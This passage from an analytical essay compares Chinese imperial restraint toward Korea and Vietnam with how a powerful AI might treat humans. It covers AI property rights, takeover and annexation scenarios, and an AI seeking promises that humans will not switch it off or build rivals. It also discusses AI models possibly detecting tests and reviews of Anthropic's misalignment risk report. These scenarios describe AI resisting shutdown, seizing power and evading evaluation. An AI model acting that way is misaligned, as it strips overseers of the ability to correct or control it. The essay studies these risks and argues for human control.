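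They also accept that an AI with property could use its wealth to become that powerful. So they would bar AIs from improving themselves without human oversight and from investing in weapons or political influence, and would require AIs to report how they use their computing power. They would not give AIs general rights to privacy or reproduction. Such rules might fail, as the Qing ban on Korean fortresses eventually did. Humans would have to keep enforcing them on AIs that were getting stronger.

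Salib and Goldstein still expect rights to reduce the danger overall, because they think a moderately powerful AI without rights would almost certainly attack. But if such an AI might wait instead, or if humans could control it for longer than Salib and Goldstein expect, giving it property could increase the danger.

### Animals and the law

Critics of this kind of proposal point out that chimpanzees and dolphins could never have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat. Humans might be just as helpless against a superintelligence.

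Defenders of the legal approach reply that everyone already lives among people who could collectively overpower them. A retired person can live comfortably on savings because the law protects property. Humans might live the same way among AIs, on income from land and investments.

The comparison with animals is a little unfair, because chimpanzees can't sign contracts or offer most of the things people want to buy, while humans could at least negotiate with an AI. The comparison with retired people has a bigger problem. Other citizens respect a retired person's property partly because they rely on the same laws themselves and expect to grow old. AIs would have a similar reason to protect human property only if they used the same laws among themselves and couldn't easily make an exception for humans.

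Humans might also lose their importance gradually without anyone breaking the law. Suppose they started with 99% of all capital and earned 5% a year, while AIs earned 10%, and everyone reinvested everything. After a century the AIs would own about half of all capital. Humans would be more than a hundred times richer, but their property would depend on the goodwill of AIs whose share kept growing.

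### How well the comparison holds

The table compares the emperor's position with the two kinds of AI power. The entries are rough judgements.

| Question | Chinese emperor | State made dominant by AI | AI system in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is deference worth? | Legitimacy at home and a quiet border | Diplomatic support and some prestige | Little, unless it needs human cooperation or values consent |
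| What does conquest cost? | Often more than the land was worth | Less as AI replaces soldiers and officials | Possibly very little |
| Whose opinion matters? | Officials, subjects and historians | Voters, courts and allies | Perhaps other AIs, and humans while it needs them |
| Can the weaker side resist? | Vietnam did, several times | Nuclear-armed states might | Only while humans control something it needs |

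An American president might gain something at home from the public support of other countries, much as the emperor did from foreign envoys. An AI system that didn't need human support to stay in power would gain much less from ceremony.

An AI power might value a promise that humans would not try to switch it off or build a rival AI. But such a promise would be more than formal deference, because it would limit what humans did. It would resemble the terms that Choson accepted in 1637. On those terms, humans might keep their courts and local governments but lose control over the technology that mattered most to their future.

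In the annexation model, deference is less likely to prevent an invasion when occupation is easier, and AI could make occupation much easier. An AI that could copy itself would have as many officials as it needed, all of whom would know the local language.

An AI might not want to govern humans. If it wanted land for power stations and data centres, humans would be in much the same position as the people of Guizhou, whose chieftains' tribute did not protect them when Chinese farmers moved in.

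Reputation is a better reason for hope. Moral appeals to the emperor won Korea some concessions, and developers have far more influence over an AI than any envoy had over the emperor, because they can train it on human moral ideas before it has any power. If the training works, the AI may respect human self-rule because it thinks it should, and deference would hardly be necessary. If the training fails, a moral appeal would have little effect, except perhaps on an AI that needed other AIs to trust it.

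Resistance would also be harder for humans than it was for Vietnam, which could wear down a hungry Chinese army and a distracted court. An AI would not need food, and there is no reason to expect it to tire of a war.

An AI power would still need electricity, chips and data centres. Salib and Goldstein point out that people who expected to lose could destroy resources the AI wanted, as retreating armies sometimes burn their own crops. This threat is strongest while humans run most of the power stations and factories. Humans who lost a war to an AI power might not be able to fight again twenty years later, as Vietnam could.

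### Unwilling or unable?

Historians still disagree about why China showed restraint, despite centuries of evidence. Evaluators of AI must also work out why an AI system shows restraint, and they have much less time to do it.

The August 2026 *Risk Report* from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses both kinds of argument. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It also claims they are very unlikely to have severe and widespread misalignment (goals that conflict with what their developers want) that the company has missed.

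In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

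Jurkovic and colleagues found that the models' good behaviour so far was weak evidence of what more capable models would do. They did not find that the models were waiting for a chance to take power. Their review was fairly light, since they relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't remove anything.

Those capabilities may not stay limited for long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the danger that AI could speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was also low in this area, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its own case, that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get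 larger.

Humans have one advantage that Koreans lacked, because they can test and retrain an AI while it is still weak. But this helps only if the tests are reliable. Anthropic also lists the possibility that its models detect tests more often than it realises. Britain's AI Security Institute said in November that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

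Qing troops arrived in Korea in 1882, after a long period of Chinese restraint. An observer in 1880 could easily have mistaken that restraint for a settled principle. The record of restraint by AI systems is only a few years long, and most of those systems could not have taken power if they had tried.

### Refusing the bargain

In November 2026 several powerful people said that humans should never have to make such a bargain. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the New York Times that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). On 30 November Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

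OpenAI doesn't think good intentions in the AI would be enough to keep humans in control. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the company's warning that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. OpenAI wants AI companies to agree on limits that could loosen as safeguards improved, and says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

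Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, took the same position that day. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He wants the G20 countries to agree in 2027 on a "Manchester Compact", under which people could tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check their work.

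Vietnam's history gives this approach some support. Its rulers usually got the best terms just after showing that they could resist, and humans are better placed to resist AI systems now than they would be after handing over power. But the companies and governments would also have to keep their promises to one another. A company that stopped while its rivals carried on might lose its lead without making anyone safer, and no authority can currently make them all stop.

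Human control would also not solve the weaker states' problem, because the humans controlling the most powerful AI would probably be American or Chinese. Forethought's strongest protection for a country like Britain was a superintelligence that the US government could never overrule, which Burnham's principle would forbid anyone to build.
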